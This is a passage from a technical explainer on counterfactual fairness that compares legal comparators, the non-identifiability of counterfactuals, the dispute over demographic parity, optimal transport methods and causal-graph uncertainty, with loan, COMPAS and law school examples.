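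Most of the difference comes from requiring separate findings of both race and sex discrimination. Among the women found only by the intersectional test, the race comparison showed average refusal rates of 93% in the control group and 23% in the test group. In the sex comparison, the rates were 96% and 94%. These women could often have made a strong claim based on race alone, which Alvarez and Ruggieri say lawyers tend to advise. The experiment supports the worry about requiring both findings, but it is weaker evidence of a harm specific to non-white women, because the intersectional test combines white women, non-white men and white men into one comparison group. Comparing non-white women separately with non-white men and with white women would be more informative.

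### Comparators in court

The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit stated the all-else-equal comparator clearly in 1996. It said that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". Nabi and Shpitser translate this into a direct effect, in which the employee's sex changes but her job characteristics stay as they are under her actual sex.

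EU law also allows a hypothetical comparator, so Mike would not have to be a real person for Clara to compare herself with him. Álvarez and Ruggieri still describe the all-else-equal comparator as the standard one. Neither they nor Nabi and Shpitser give an example of a court accepting an adjusted comparator built from a causal model. In 2025, Álvarez and Ruggieri wrote that causal fairness methods had not been used outside academic circles, so courts have probably had little opportunity to consider such a comparator.

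Courts can still consider disadvantages that someone brings to a decision. In the EU, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts members of a protected group at a disadvantage. The closest American equivalent is disparate impact. Either kind of claim can rest on comparing groups, without reconstructing what one person's life would have been. A US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, which is not a legal test, compares selection rates and treats a ratio below 80% as a possible sign of discrimination. The original lender's ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%.

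The type of claim also affects the available defences. In principle, a decision-maker under EU law cannot justify direct discrimination, but it can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate. If Clara argued that counting papers disadvantages mothers, the university could reply that it needs productive researchers. Evidence from an adjusted comparator would at most establish a *prima facie* case, which shifts the burden of proof to the university.

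### Choosing between them

The best reason to use an all-else-equal comparator is that it isolates what the decision-maker did. The lender in the example did not set women's wages, and a lender that ignores the effect of low wages on repayment may leave borrowers with debts they can't afford. The comparison is also easier to explain and check, because it doesn't require a model of how sex affects a career. It works especially well when the relevant feature has little to do with the protected attribute. Álvarez and Ruggieri give the example of orchestras that put a screen between the musician and the judges. The judges can still hear how well someone plays, and they have no reason to adjust their assessment for sex.

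But comparing people with equal features doesn't account for how those features relate to the protected attribute. An employer who removes names from résumés may still see an applicant's high school and extracurricular activities, which can be linked to race. Someone must also judge which features should be equal. If the university's records included parenthood, Clara's closest match would be a father with 12 papers, and he might not have lost as much time to childcare as she did.

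Supporters of the adjusted comparator can argue that if Clara had to work harder than Mike to publish 12 papers, treating their records as equal ignores part of what she achieved. Álvarez and Ruggieri also cite Wachter and colleagues' view that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means changing unequal conditions as well as treating people consistently within them. The original lender would pass an all-else-equal test however large the pay gap became.

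The adjustment depends on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri say there is no ground truth for that model. They want the people involved to agree on one. They also acknowledge that looking for indirect discrimination where everyone already expects bias can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank and a woman suing it have opposite interests in the income equation, and a small change to it can decide the case. If being a woman lowers income by 9,000, the woman who earns 35,000 would have reached the lender's threshold as a man. If it lowers income by 8,000, she would have fallen short by 1,000.

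## Why observed data do not determine the counterfactual

The bank and the woman suing it may not be able to settle their argument over the income equation by collecting more data. Data can rule out some equations, such as one that predicts the wrong average income for women. But several equations can fit the same data perfectly and give different answers for what one woman would have earned as a man. This can happen even when everyone accepts the same causal graph and there are no hidden common causes.

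### Two coins

Suppose a fair coin decides a person's protected attribute A, and a second fair coin decides U, the only background variable. The record contains a single feature X, which is 0 or 1, and the classifier outputs X. Here are two possible equations for X:

- **Model 1:** X = U
- **Model 2:** X = A xor U, which is 1 when the two coins differ and 0 when they match

The table lists the four equally common kinds of people, their actual X, and the X they would have had if A had taken its other value.

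| A | U | Model 1: actual X | Model 1: X with other A | Model 2: actual X | Model 2: X with other A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under both models, each combination of A and X makes up a quarter of the records, so no dataset of A and X can distinguish the models. Even if a researcher could assign A at random, the results wouldn't distinguish them, because half of the people assigned each value would have X = 1 under both models.

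The two models nevertheless imply opposite counterfactuals. Under Model 1, changing A changes nobody's decision, so the classifier is counterfactually fair to everyone. Under Model 2, changing A changes everybody's decision, so the classifier is counterfactually fair to no one. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. The switch rate here is not identifiable, because both 0% and 100% are consistent with the data and assumptions.

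Agreeing on a graph with an arrow from A to X would rule out Model 1, in which A has no effect on X, but it would not determine the switch rate. Suppose a tenth of the population follows the second equation and the rest follow the first. A now affects X, the data are the same as before, and the switch rate is 10%. If nine tenths follow the second equation instead, the data are still the same but the switch rate is 90%.

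Anyone who could observe U could tell which model was true, but no record contains U. Testing the same person with both values of A would also work, as long as U stayed the same between the tests, but this is impossible when A is the person's race or sex from birth.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, describe as seeing, doing and imagining. Two models can imply the same observations and the same result for every experiment, yet differ at the third level. Counterfactual fairness is a third-level condition. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that infinitely many structural equations fit the same observational or experimental data, and that whatever survives testing is a provisional conjecture. The statistician Philip Dawid goes further and calls such assumptions metaphysical, though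 he accepts that counterfactual models have some uses.

### The dispute over demographic parity

The two-coin classifier satisfies demographic parity under both models, since half of each group gets each decision. If parity is all anyone can check, counterfactual fairness may amount to nothing more than parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) defend roughly this view with two theorems in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*.

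The first theorem says that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. It assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. The argument averages the fairness condition over a whole group:

1. If the predictor is fair, each woman has the same chance of approval as she would have had as a man.
2. Averaging over all women, their actual approval rate equals the rate they would have had as men.
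3. Background variables have the same distribution in both groups, so the women's rate as men would equal the actual men's rate.
4. The two actual rates are therefore equal.

This makes parity a useful test. The original lender approves 30% of women and 80% of men, so under the theorem's assumption it can't be counterfactually fair, whatever the income equation is.

Conversely, by the second theorem, any predictor satisfying parity can be "trivially modified" into a counterfactually fair one. The proof names the predictor's own output U. Because of parity, this new U is independent of the protected attribute. The modified predictor returns U, so changing the attribute while holding U fixed cannot change the prediction.

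In the two-coin example, this construction sets U equal to X, which gives Model 1. If Model 2 is true, the classifier still treats everyone unfairly. The theorem therefore shows that the classifier is fair under some causal model, which need not be the true one.

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, identifies this as the error. He calls it reification, which here means treating a mathematical construction as though it were a real cause. His counterexample uses a feature with a normal distribution in each group. Let X₀ and X₁ be the values a person would have with A = 0 and with A = 1. Data and experiments can reveal the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each. They cannot reveal the correlation ρ between the two, because nobody ever has both values. Now take the predictor

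Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A,

which measures how far someone is from their own group's average. It has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies parity for every ρ. But it is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1, when everyone would keep their relative position in the other group.

Silva also compares two equations, X = A + ε and X = A + ε_A. A person has the same error term for every value of A in the first equation, but a different one for each value in the second. No experiment can detect the difference if the error terms all have the same distribution. A linear predictor that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair under the first equation (when the variables are normally distributed) but generally not under the second. Inferring counterfactual fairness from parity therefore requires a strong causal assumption.

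He points out that the first theorem, too, can fail when the classifier uses a feature that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. For example, the student lender that looked only at the mother's income is counterfactually fair if only the applicant's race is protected, but it approves the two racial groups at different rates.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, and reply that they consider the case where the analyst has only a predictor and may build any model. Their theorem is correct in that case, but it doesn't justify the paper's title. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) prove a very similar result but draw the opposite conclusion. They show that for any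 classifier satisfying parity, some pairing of people across groups makes it counterfactually fair. They present this as an ethical risk, because a company could choose the pairing that makes its classifier look good.

### The experiments behind the dispute

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six algorithms on the law school data, with further tests on healthcare and loans. Three algorithms were based on Kusner and colleagues' three levels, two were simple methods for achieving parity, and one had no fairness constraint. One of the simple methods rescales each biased label y using the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group, μ_a and σ_a, and those of the whole population, μ and σ:

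ŷ = μ + σ(y − μ_a) / σ_a

This is the same formula as in Silva's counterexample, apart from the overall mean and spread. Rosenblatt and Witter report that the two simple methods beat the three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed.

The comparison favours the simple methods in two ways. First, some of the fairness measures test whether predictions are distributed alike across groups, which is what the simple methods aim for. The two-coin classifier would pass such a test perfectly under either model. Second, Rosenblatt and Witter replaced Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 with fairness through unawareness, and Silva says the two approaches could hardly be more different. Still, the experiments show that complicated causal software may fail even to achieve parity.

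The same paper also proposes that a fair predictor should preserve the order of people within each group. The two simple methods do this by design, while the existing algorithms reordered people considerably. Rosenblatt and Witter show that under some causal models no predictor can both preserve this order and be counterfactually fair. Silva observes that this seems to refute the claimed equivalence, since the simple methods satisfy parity and preserve order. The paper's reply is again that the second theorem uses its own trivial causal model.

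Silva is right about the logic, but Rosenblatt and Witter have a practical point. Someone who claims that a classifier is counterfactually fair, and can offer only its group rates as evidence, has shown only parity. Recent related work on ranking law school applicants, published by MCML, a machine learning centre in Munich, finds that some methods remove disparities between groups without recovering what would have happened to the individual. These methods may therefore rank people unfairly.

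Another response is to change the definition. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) redraws the random noise in the counterfactual world instead of carrying it over. Counterfactual fairness then becomes demographic parity among people who share the same latent variable, the unrecorded characteristic that does carry over. If U in the two-coin example counts as noise, the classifier is fair under both models, and the disagreement disappears. But the definition now compares a woman with men who share her latent variable rather than with herself as a man.

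### Additive errors and preserved ranks

Using the original definition requires an assumption that selects one counterfactual. A variation on the loan example shows how much the choice of assumption matters. Suppose women's incomes, again in thousands, are normally distributed with mean 40 and standard deviation 5, and men's with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The lender still approves incomes of at least 44, and a woman earning 35 asks what would have happened if she had been a man.

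The simplest assumption is that sex adds or subtracts a fixed amount and the remaining error stays the same. The average gap is 10, so she would have earned 45 and the lender would have approved. Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 model of law school grades works this way.

In this example, the data count against the assumption. If the error had the same distribution for both sexes, men's and women's incomes would have the same spread, but they don't. Adding 10 to every woman's income also implies that 88% of women would have been approved had they been men, although the lender approves only 73% of actual men. De Lara and colleagues found that a linear model of the law school data had a similar fault, because it gave some students a counterfactual grade average above the maximum of 4.0. A modeller could keep the fixed shift by letting the error depend on sex, but would then have to explain that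 dependence.

A second assumption is rank preservation, under which people keep their relative position when they change group. The formula is

x′ = F_men⁻¹(F_women(x)),

where F gives the share of the group earning at most a certain amount, and F⁻¹ turns a share back into an income. A woman earning 35 is one standard deviation below the women's average, at about the 16th percentile. A man at the 16th percentile earns 40, so the lender would still have refused her. Pinto and colleagues' counterfactual records follow this rule.

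The two answers, 45 and 40, fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Zhou and colleagues' limit on the harm from small errors is little help here, because the decision changes abruptly at the threshold.

Rank preservation reproduces the men's incomes exactly, but so do other rules, two of which are in the table. In the first, a woman's income is independent of what she would have earned as a man (ρ = 0 in Silva's terms). In the second, the lowest-earning women would have been the highest-earning men (ρ = −1).

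| Assumption | Her income as a man | Decision as a man | Refused women who would gain approval | Approved women who would lose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shift | 45 | approve | 85% | 0% |
| Ranks preserved | 40 | refuse | 65% | 0% |
| Incomes unrelated | uncertain, mean 50 | approve, with probability 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Ranks reversed | 60 | approve | 92% | 100% |

The last three rows fit the recorded incomes equally well. Complete reversal and perfect preservation are both hard to believe. If the correlation between the two incomes were 0.9, the woman earning 35 would have a 25% chance of approval as a man.

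Rank preservation is the assumption that whatever holds her back compared with other women would hold her back just as much compared with other men if she were a man. This is plausible if she ranks low because she is less experienced than most women her age, but less plausible if the reason is that her employer penalises mothers, since fathers might face no such penalty.

Rosenblatt and Witter's rescaling method relies on the same assumption, though they do not state it. If the incomes are the labels being rescaled, the method gives a woman earning 35 and a man earning 40 the same score. This is counterfactually fair if ranks are preserved, but unfair to the woman under every other rule in the table.

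### When the assumptions fix every counterfactual

Chen and Du prove that a stronger set of assumptions identifies every counterfactual in a model. For features that are single numbers, the assumptions are:

1. The causal order of the variables is known.
2. The background variables are independent of one another, so there are no hidden common causes.
3. Each feature always rises, or always falls, with its own background variable, and the direction is the same whatever values the causes take.
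4. The distribution of the recorded data is known, with no gaps in the range of possible values.

The third assumption does the most to narrow down the counterfactual. With a single feature such as income, it implies rank preservation. It would also exclude Model 2 of the two coins, where U = 1 raises X if A = 0 and lowers it if A = 1.

With several features, people keep their rank one feature at a time, in causal order. Suppose sex influences weekly hours, and both influence income. If a woman is at the 60th percentile for hours among women, her counterfactual hours are the 60th percentile among men. If her income is at the 70th percentile among women who work her actual hours, her counterfactual income is the 70th percentile among men who work her counterfactual hours. Matching income first and then hours would generally give a different record, so the causal order has to be known.

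The theorem doesn't require anyone to recover the background variables themselves. Writing U in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, or as a percentile, changes the equations but not what a woman would have earned as a man. Chen and Du call two models exogenously isomorphic if they differ only by such a relabelling. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) illustrates this with a robot. Asking what would have happened if the robot had acted differently requires holding fixed the friction and small errors of position in that attempt, however they are measured.

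Chen and Du tested neural networks built on these assumptions on 50 synthetic causal models with three to eight variables, for which the true counterfactuals were known. The best type of network had an average error of 0.37 when the assumptions held, 2.64 when the causal order was reversed, and 1.69 when the background variables were dependent. The two higher averages are very uncertain, and for another type of network, dependent background variables raised the error only from 0.46 to 0.53. Chen and Du trained the networks only on the recorded variables, which are all a lender would have, but without the true counterfactuals a lender couldn't measure the error.

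Loan files also contain many features the theorem doesn't cover, such as marital status or the number of missed payments. Thousands of applicants share the value "no missed payments", so they have no distinct ranks to preserve, and each of their records is compatible with many values of the background variable.

### Nearest neighbours, optimal transport and FlipTest

Some methods use no causal equations and instead look for a counterpart in the other group. The simplest looks for the smallest change in the record. For a woman earning 35, the nearest man also earns 35, so this method reproduces the all-else-equal comparator, even though he is at about the 7th percentile for men and she is at the 16th for women. De Lara and colleagues give the example of a man who concludes that as a woman he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. Such women exist but are rare, and the method gives this result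 because it ignores how height and weight depend on sex. Counterfactual situation testing avoids this by adjusting the record before searching for neighbours.

Optimal transport instead matches whole groups, pairing women with men so that every man is used and the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. If two women earn 35 and 45 and two men earn 40 and 60, pairing them in order of earnings gives a total of 5² + 15² = 250, while crossing the pairs gives 25² + 5² = 650. The method therefore pairs them in order. With a single numerical feature, it always produces the rank-preserving match.

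It also works with several features, where people have no single rank. De Lara and colleagues applied it to the body measurements of 260 women and 247 men. It maps a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg to a woman who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg. Matching height and weight separately by percentile would have produced some combinations that are not typical of women.

Black and colleagues introduced this approach to fairness testing in 2020 with FlipTest. An auditor uses optimal transport to find each person's counterpart in the other group and checks whether the classifier treats the two alike. The auditor needs records from both groups and access to the classifier, but not a causal graph. Black and colleagues reported that the counterparts were nearly identical to those from a causal model.

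De Lara and colleagues explain when this agreement should occur. Three conditions concern the causal model:

- No other recorded feature causes the protected attribute, and it shares no hidden common cause with them.
- Each record determines the background variables exactly.
- The causal model's rule for turning a record into its counterpart is the gradient of a convex function.

They also require continuous features with finite variance. In one dimension, the third condition means that the rule never reverses the order of any two people. In several dimensions it is stricter, but a linear model with additive errors always satisfies it, because it shifts everyone in the group by the same amount. This may explain the close agreement on the law school data, where researchers usually assume such a model.

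A small change to the equations can break the agreement. In one of De Lara and colleagues' examples, the protected attribute S is 0 or 1 and

X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = S·X₁² + U₂.

A person with S = 0, X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1 would have had the same X₁ but X₂ = 5 if S had been 1. The errors are additive and there are no hidden common causes. But the rule that maps people to their counterfactuals is not a gradient, because X₁ affects the change in X₂ while X₂ has no matching effect on the change in X₁. Optimal transport therefore gives a different answer. If U₁ and U₂ are independent, it has to change X₁ for some people, although the attribute has no influence on X₁. An auditor with only the two groups' records could not detect the mistake, because the transported records match the other group perfectly.

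Distance also depends on units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars gives differences in income more weight relative to differences in hours, which can change who is paired with whom. An auditor therefore has to choose a scale as well as a method.

Dance and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Causal Inference with Cocycles*, criticise optimal transport methods because they estimate each transformation between groups separately. With three racial groups, moving someone from the first group to the second and then to the third may give a different record from moving them directly to the third. Dance and Bloem-Reddy's method requires the two routes to give the same result. They prove that the resulting transformation gives the individual's true counterfactual if it is unique and Pearl's stronger causal assumptions hold, but requiring consistency does not remove the need for those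 assumptions.

### Neural counterfactual generators

Other methods train a neural network to produce counterfactual records. One common type, the variational autoencoder, compresses each record into a few latent variables and learns to rebuild the record from them and the protected attribute. To generate a counterfactual, the program keeps the latent variables and rebuilds the record with a different value of the protected attribute. These steps resemble abduction, action and prediction, but the network is trained to rebuild records, so its latent variables need not be the true background variables. They may also still carry information about race or sex.

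In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems with such methods, identification and consistency. They write that without assumptions that identify the counterfactual, no method can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, "even with infinite data". Consistency means that an estimate approaches the true value as the data grow. Many existing methods lack it, so they can produce unfair predictions even when the counterfactual is identifiable. The paper lists three well-known autoencoders, mCEVAE, DCEVAE and ADVAE, among the methods without guarantees.

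Ma and colleagues' method trains two competing networks. The generator converts a person's record into a version for the other group, and the discriminator classifies records as real or generated. Training continues until the discriminator can't tell them apart, at which point the "men" generated from women's records resemble actual men.

By itself, this resemblance only ensures that the groups match. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that a single numerical feature always rises or always falls with its background variable. They prove that two counterfactuals then remain:

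x′ = F_men⁻¹(F_women(x)) or x′ = F_men⁻¹(1 − F_women(x)).

The first preserves ranks and the second reverses them, so the woman earning 35 would have earned either 40 or 60. Chen and Du get a single answer because they also assume the direction is the same in both groups. Ma and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They train ten generators and penalise the predictor using whichever one makes it look least fair. They note that the two answers are nearly the same when the feature varies little within each group.

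When the answers are far apart, this caution makes the predictor much less accurate. To be fair under both, it must treat a woman earning 35,000 like a man earning 40,000 and like a man earning 60,000, and it must treat the man earning 60,000 like a woman earning 45,000. The two women would then get the same prediction despite the 10,000 difference in their incomes, because each is 5,000 from the women's average. The method avoids this extreme by balancing the penalty against accuracy, but it then doesn't guarantee that the predictor is fair under either answer.

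Ma and colleagues tested the method on 101,570 simulated law students, for whom they could calculate the true counterfactuals. It did up to about 30% better than earlier methods on a score that combines accuracy with counterfactual fairness. They declined to rank the methods on real data, since nobody knows the true counterfactuals there.

They did apply it to COMPAS, where it lowered the share of Black defendants wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 42.0% to 35.2%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 66.4% to 67.5%, but the share of reoffenders the predictor missed also rose, from 26.9% to 30.3%. These figures compare predictions with what defendants did over two years, so they would be the same whether the generator had found the right counterfactual for each defendant or had only matched the two groups.

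## Uncertain causal graphs and hidden common causes

Auditors seldom know the causal graph, so they usually have to guess it or learn it from data. The records usually omit a variable that influences two of the recorded features.

### Why the graph is seldom known

Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, according to Valério and colleagues, so nobody can consider them all by hand. The variables form 45 pairs, and each pair can have an arrow in either direction or no arrow, which makes 3⁴⁵ (about 3 × 10²¹) combinations. Causal graphs can't contain loops, in which a variable causes itself, and this rules out most of the combinations.

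Causal discovery algorithms search for graphs that fit the data, mainly by checking which variables are independent of one another. Suppose disability and income are both related to occupation, but are unrelated to each other among people in the same occupation. Three graphs fit this pattern equally well:

- disability → occupation → income
- disability ← occupation → income
- disability ← occupation ← income

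In the first graph, disability affects which jobs people get, while in the second, some jobs disable people. More records of disability, occupation and income would not show which graph is correct. The data could rule out disability → occupation ← income, because disability and income would then be unrelated overall but related within an occupation. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and many discovery algorithms return the whole class.

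This matters for a lender that wants to use only features that disability does not influence. Under the second graph, the lender can use both occupation and income. Under the first, where the arrow between disability and occupation is reversed, disability influences both features, so the lender can use neither. A lender that also protected the causes of disability would have to drop both features under either graph.

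Reversing an arrow can change which variables are descendants of the protected attribute, even if the arrow does not touch that attribute. Suppose sex influences occupation, and people in some occupations often hold a professional certificate. If the certificate helps people get the job, it is not a descendant of sex, but if employers send their staff to earn it after hiring them, it is. Data can help distinguish the two cases because men and women hold the certificate at different rates only in the second, but a small sample may miss the difference.

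The same check works for any attribute that shares no causes, recorded or hidden, with the other features. Unless two effects cancel exactly, the features that differ between the groups are the attribute's descendants. But learning a whole graph takes many such tests, and Chikahara (2026) warns in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* that their errors accumulate. Chikahara therefore groups variables into clusters, such as all medical results, and learns only the arrows between clusters. The resulting guarantee applies to groups of people rather than individuals, and it still assumes no hidden common causes.

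### Repeating the search on resampled data

Valério and colleagues accept that the graph is uncertain and measure how much the uncertainty affects an audit:

1. Write down what is already known, such as that nothing in the file causes race.
2. Resample the data with replacement, run a discovery algorithm, and list every graph in the class it returns. Repeat this many times.
3. Fit a structural causal model to each graph and generate everyone's counterfactual record.
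4. Run the classifier on these records and report the average and spread of the switch rates (the shares of people whose decisions change).

The experiment used 100 resamples and 1,000 simulated people, each with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the positive switch rate for a logistic regression that did not receive A. Two other types of classifier gave similar results.

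| Prior knowledge | Graphs | Average switch rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% | 0–60% |
| A comes before both features | 109 | 57.9% | 50–67% |
| A stricter causal order | 100 | 57.6% | 50–63% |
| No order, but no arrow from A to X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0–7% |

Placing A first removed two thirds of the graphs. If the resamples were similar in both runs, the 218 discarded graphs had an average switch rate of about 2%. The first row's average of 20.5% therefore describes hardly any of the graphs, because it mixes a large group in which changing A does almost nothing with a smaller group in which it changes most refusals. The last row shows that a wrong assumption can produce a confident finding of fairness.

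Valério and colleagues used the Broward County records for COMPAS, the reoffending score used in US courts, but trained their own classifiers to predict reoffending, without race as an input. The next table gives the results under strong prior knowledge, which placed race, age and sex before all other variables in the causal graph and allowed no arrows among the three. The first column of rates covers white defendants whom the classifier predicted would not reoffend, and the second covers Black defendants whom it predicted would. With no prior knowledge, the average switch rates were lower and their ranges wider.

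| Classifier | Prediction would worsen if Black | Prediction would improve if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7–42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7–37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8–28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2–28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5–29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4–41.7%) |

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 census records, and the classifiers predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With no prior knowledge, the audit pointed to no discrimination by sex, but with high uncertainty. With sex, age, race and native country placed first in the causal order, it found unfairness towards women with high confidence. The clearest change was that a larger share of the men predicted to earn more than $50,000 would have lost that prediction had they been women, and the range for that share narrowed. The graph counts for this run contain a mistake, because 16 graphs cannot form the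 29 equivalence classes listed when every class contains at least one graph.

The ranges are narrow in large part because Valério and colleagues fitted linear models for COMPAS and Adult. If race has no causes and every equation is linear, changing race shifts each feature by roughly the average gap between the groups, whichever way the arrows among the other features point. As a result, hundreds of graphs can produce nearly the same counterfactual record. This would explain why strong prior knowledge made the switch rates steadier in both datasets even though the arrows leading from race and sex became less certain.

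As with the law school grades above 4.0, a fixed shift can create impossible records, such as a negative number of prior convictions. The ranges don't account for this problem or for hidden common causes, which the method assumes don't exist.

### Bounding the violation near the protected attribute

An equivalence class can contain too many graphs to list. Su, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, learn only the arrows around the protected attribute and then sort the other features into three groups:

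- A definite non-descendant is unrelated to the protected attribute once the attribute's own causes are taken into account.
- A definite descendant stays related to it even after the method also accounts for neighbouring features whose arrows are undetermined.
- A possible descendant is any other feature.

If a person's record contains three possible descendants, there are 2³ = 8 ways to decide which of them would change with the attribute. The method calculates the counterfactual probability of the decision for each of the eight and reports the lowest and highest. Su and colleagues tested these bounds on simulated data with 20 variables and 40 arrows, where they could calculate the true effect. The four rows below are for people with different values of two features.

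| True change in probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | 0.173 | 0.446 |
| −0.055 | −0.098 | 0.188 |
| 0.211 | −0.023 | 0.232 |
| 0.146 | −0.102 | 0.197 |

All four intervals contain the true value. Three of them also contain zero, including the one for the largest effect.

Su and colleagues then use the bounds to repair a classifier. They change some of its decisions at random, choosing the probabilities so that the worst-case violation is at most 0.05 and accuracy falls as little as possible. The table compares the repaired classifier with a network trained on all attributes and one trained without the protected attribute.

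| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS violation | Adult accuracy | Adult violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 68.3% | 0.232 | 78.7% | 0.193 |
| Attribute removed | 68.0% | 0.226 | 78.0% | 0.153 |
| Repaired | 65.2% | 0.048 | 75.3% | 0.043 |

Nobody knows the true graph for these datasets, so Su and colleagues drew one at random from the class that a discovery algorithm returned and measured violations against it. The results show that the repair works under uncertainty within that class, but they are not evidence that the class contains the true graph.

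One of the comparison methods used only definite non-descendants, so by Kusner and colleagues' lemma its violation on COMPAS should have been zero, but it was 0.188. Perhaps training and scoring used different graphs, in which case the 0.188 illustrates how much harm a mistaken graph can do.

### Training one predictor for several models

Sometimes a few experts each have a different, complete causal model. In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) train a single predictor to be nearly fair under all of these models.

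Exact counterfactual fairness is too strict to require under several causal models at once. Suppose one expert thinks being a woman lowers income by 10,000 and another thinks the effect is 5,000. To be fair under both models, a lender must treat a woman earning 35,000 like a man earning 45,000 and also like a man earning 40,000, so those two men must receive the same decision. The same argument for a woman earning 40,000 links men earning 45,000 and 50,000, and so on up the scale. A lender that favours higher incomes will therefore break the condition somewhere. Russell and colleagues argue that as the number of rival models grows, the only classifiers that remain fair under all of them treat everyone the same.

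They therefore allow a person's score to change by up to ε. If a model leaves the background variables uncertain, the change must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · Σⱼ average of max(0, |f(x, a) − f(x′ⱼ, a′)| − ε)

where f is the predictor's score and x′ⱼ is the counterfactual record according to model j. Changes smaller than ε cost nothing, and larger ones cost more as λ rises. Russell and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which the condition holds for 95% of people under every model. Once trained, the predictor needs no causal model to score a new applicant.

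A lender facing the two experts could add 7,500 to every woman's income before scoring it. The woman earning 35,000 would then be scored as if she earned 42,500, which is 2,500 less than her counterpart's income under one model and 2,500 more under the other. If each 1,000 of income adds 0.01 to the score, her score differs from her counterpart's by only 0.025 under either model. But with an approval threshold of 44,000, the lender would refuse her and approve the counterpart from the first model, who earns 45,000.

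Russell and colleagues tried the method on the law school data, using two models from the 2017 work on counterfactual fairness, and on COMPAS, using two models that differ in some of their causal arrows. On the law school data, prediction error rose as they made ε smaller. On COMPAS, even fairly strict settings predicted clearly better than a constant. Some of their other settings were loose, with δ as high as 0.5, which allows the prediction to change by more than ε up to half the time.

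Russell and colleagues reject the simpler option of averaging the experts' separate predictors because the average could be very unfair under one model or even all of them, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. A reviewer of their NeurIPS paper objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where the list would come from. Training on every model on the list gives no protection against a hidden common cause that they all omit.

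### A hidden common cause in the loan example

Now A = 1 stands for immigrants and A = 0 for locals, and income in thousands is still X = 50 − 10A + U. Immigrants earn 10 less on average. An immigrant earning 35 would have earned 45 as a local, and the lender would have approved them because its threshold is 44.

Now suppose that the region a person's family comes from affects both income and the chance of being an immigrant. Some locals have families from the same regions, but the lender does not record region. The true equation is

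X = 50 − 5A − R + W

where R is the income lost because of region, which averages 5 among immigrants and 0 among locals, and W is everything else, which averages 0 in both groups. Immigrants still earn 40 on average and locals 50, so the averages fit the old equation perfectly. But half the gap is due to region, which stays the same when only immigrant status changes. For the immigrant earning 35, W − R is −10. As a local from the same region, this person would have earned 50 − 10 = 40, and the lender would still have refused.

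A hidden cause can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If people who emigrate tend to be more ambitious than those who stay, and ambition raises income, the average gap understates how much being an immigrant lowers their income.

A lender can do harm by basing its correction on the wrong equation. Suppose it requires an income of 49 from locals and 39 from immigrants, to make up for the full gap of 10. It approves an immigrant who earns 40, but it would have refused the same person as a local earning 45. The rule is counterfactually fair under the wrong equation but not under the true one.

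### Sensitivity analysis

Because the strength of a hidden cause is unknown, researchers vary it and check whether the conclusion changes. *Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) distinguishes methods that calculate the range of possible effects for a hidden cause of a given strength from methods that find how strong a hidden cause must be to explain the effect away. The second calculation is easy for the immigrant earning 35. If the applicant had not been an immigrant, the lender would have approved the loan only if being an immigrant lowers income by at least 9, so the complaint fails if region accounts for more than a tenth of the gap.

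*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to a predictor built to be counterfactually fair. In its law school example, race influences college grades, and both race and grades influence LSAT scores. Model A assumes that the error terms for grades and LSAT scores are independent, while Model B allows them to be correlated, as they would be if a hidden factor such as family income raised both grades and scores.

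1. Fit Model A and train a predictor on its error terms, which makes it fair if Model A is true.
2. Choose a correlation p and fit Model B with that value.
3. Generate each student's counterfactual record from Model B.
4. Run the predictor on the actual and counterfactual records. Average the squared differences between its two predictions, and call the result counterfactual unfairness.
5. Repeat for other values of p.

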